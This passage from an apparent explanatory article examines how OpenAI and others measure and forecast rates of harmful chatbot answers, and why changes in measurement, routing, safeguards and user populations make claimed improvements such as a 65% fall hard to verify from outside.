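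OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in about 47 of every 100,000 answers, and the rate measured after release was 63. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts about the same overall rate of rule-breaking as for GPT-5.5, with roughly 40% fewer bad mental-health answers and 40% more disallowed sexual content. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one of these changes could be due to chance.

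The forecasts can't simply be read as a trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicts about 56 harassing answers per 100,000, and the GPT-5.6 card predicts 8.6, which is 85% lower. When OpenAI simulated both models with its newer software, it found no significant change in harassment, so nearly all of the difference must come from the way it measured. The company also said that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because the software had changed too much.

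Scores on hard cases have the same problem. The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and 0.688 in the GPT-5.1 card, published 16 days later.

### Was it the training?

OpenAI changed several other things around the time it retrained the model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in September that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the company had started testing this routing for individual messages. If a different model answers the riskiest messages, bad answers can become rarer even if the model that users chose has not improved. The October update also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI attributes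 the 65% fall in bad answers about self-harm to the improved model and "additional safeguards" together.

OpenAI added more safeguards in 2026. Safety summaries carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next, and classifiers introduced for GPT-5.6 monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The company also changes the system prompt between releases. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models.

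The overall rate of harmful answers can also change because users change. It is the share of conversations in which harm is possible multiplied by the share of those that the model handles badly. If people in distress stop using a chatbot, perhaps because they dislike its more careful answers, the first share falls and the product looks safer. To estimate such effects, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period and from GPT-5.2's period. The rate of one kind of misbehaviour differed between the two sets by a factor of about 2.5, more than most of the differences between successive models.

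The tests on hard cases avoid some of this, because OpenAI runs them without the surrounding safeguards. The rise from 27% to 92% on mental health suggests that the model improved, at least on the kind of conversation the test contains. But it doesn't show which part of the training helped. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the clinicians' material and one without, and give both to similar users. The October report doesn't include this comparison. When OpenAI did compare matched models for GPT-5's safe-completion training, the share of safe answers rose only from 87% to 90%.

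### What outsiders can check

Outside testers without access to logs can hold their own conversations with a model. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested Claude using accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back. But the organisation judged it unreliable for teenagers' mental-health support because it often misjudged when to inform, listen or refer someone to help. Such testing can reveal failures but can't show how many users encounter them.

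Developers' own test scores have the same limit. According to Toolnavs, a website about AI tools, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that showed a clear, high risk of suicide or self-harm. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's reported declines in harmful answers in real traffic.

Public conversations offer a rough substitute for private ones. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the resulting failure rates were within a factor of about three of those in ChatGPT's real traffic, even though the conversations were two to three years old. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to confirm a 65% fall, which is itself a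 change by a factor of about three. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll also found much larger errors for failures linked to tools and long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat.

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's predictions more directly, because Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions for GPT-5.4. They revised these predictions after the model's release but before looking at the results. Outsiders can compare the predictions with the published rates, but they can't regrade the conversations or find out whether the excluded traffic was worse.

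Anthropic has tried a limited form of outside access. In a pilot called Anthropic Insights, it gave outside groups results from Claude conversations held in April and May 2026. One partner, METR, which evaluates AI models, used a sample spanning a model release to compare how people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before and after. The comparison did not cover harmful answers. Anthropic paid for the work and reviewed every result before sharing it, so the partners depended on the company for the data and for permission to see the findings. A similar arrangement could test a claim like OpenAI's 65%, as long as the outside group chose the definition of a bad answer and applied it to conversations from before and after the update.
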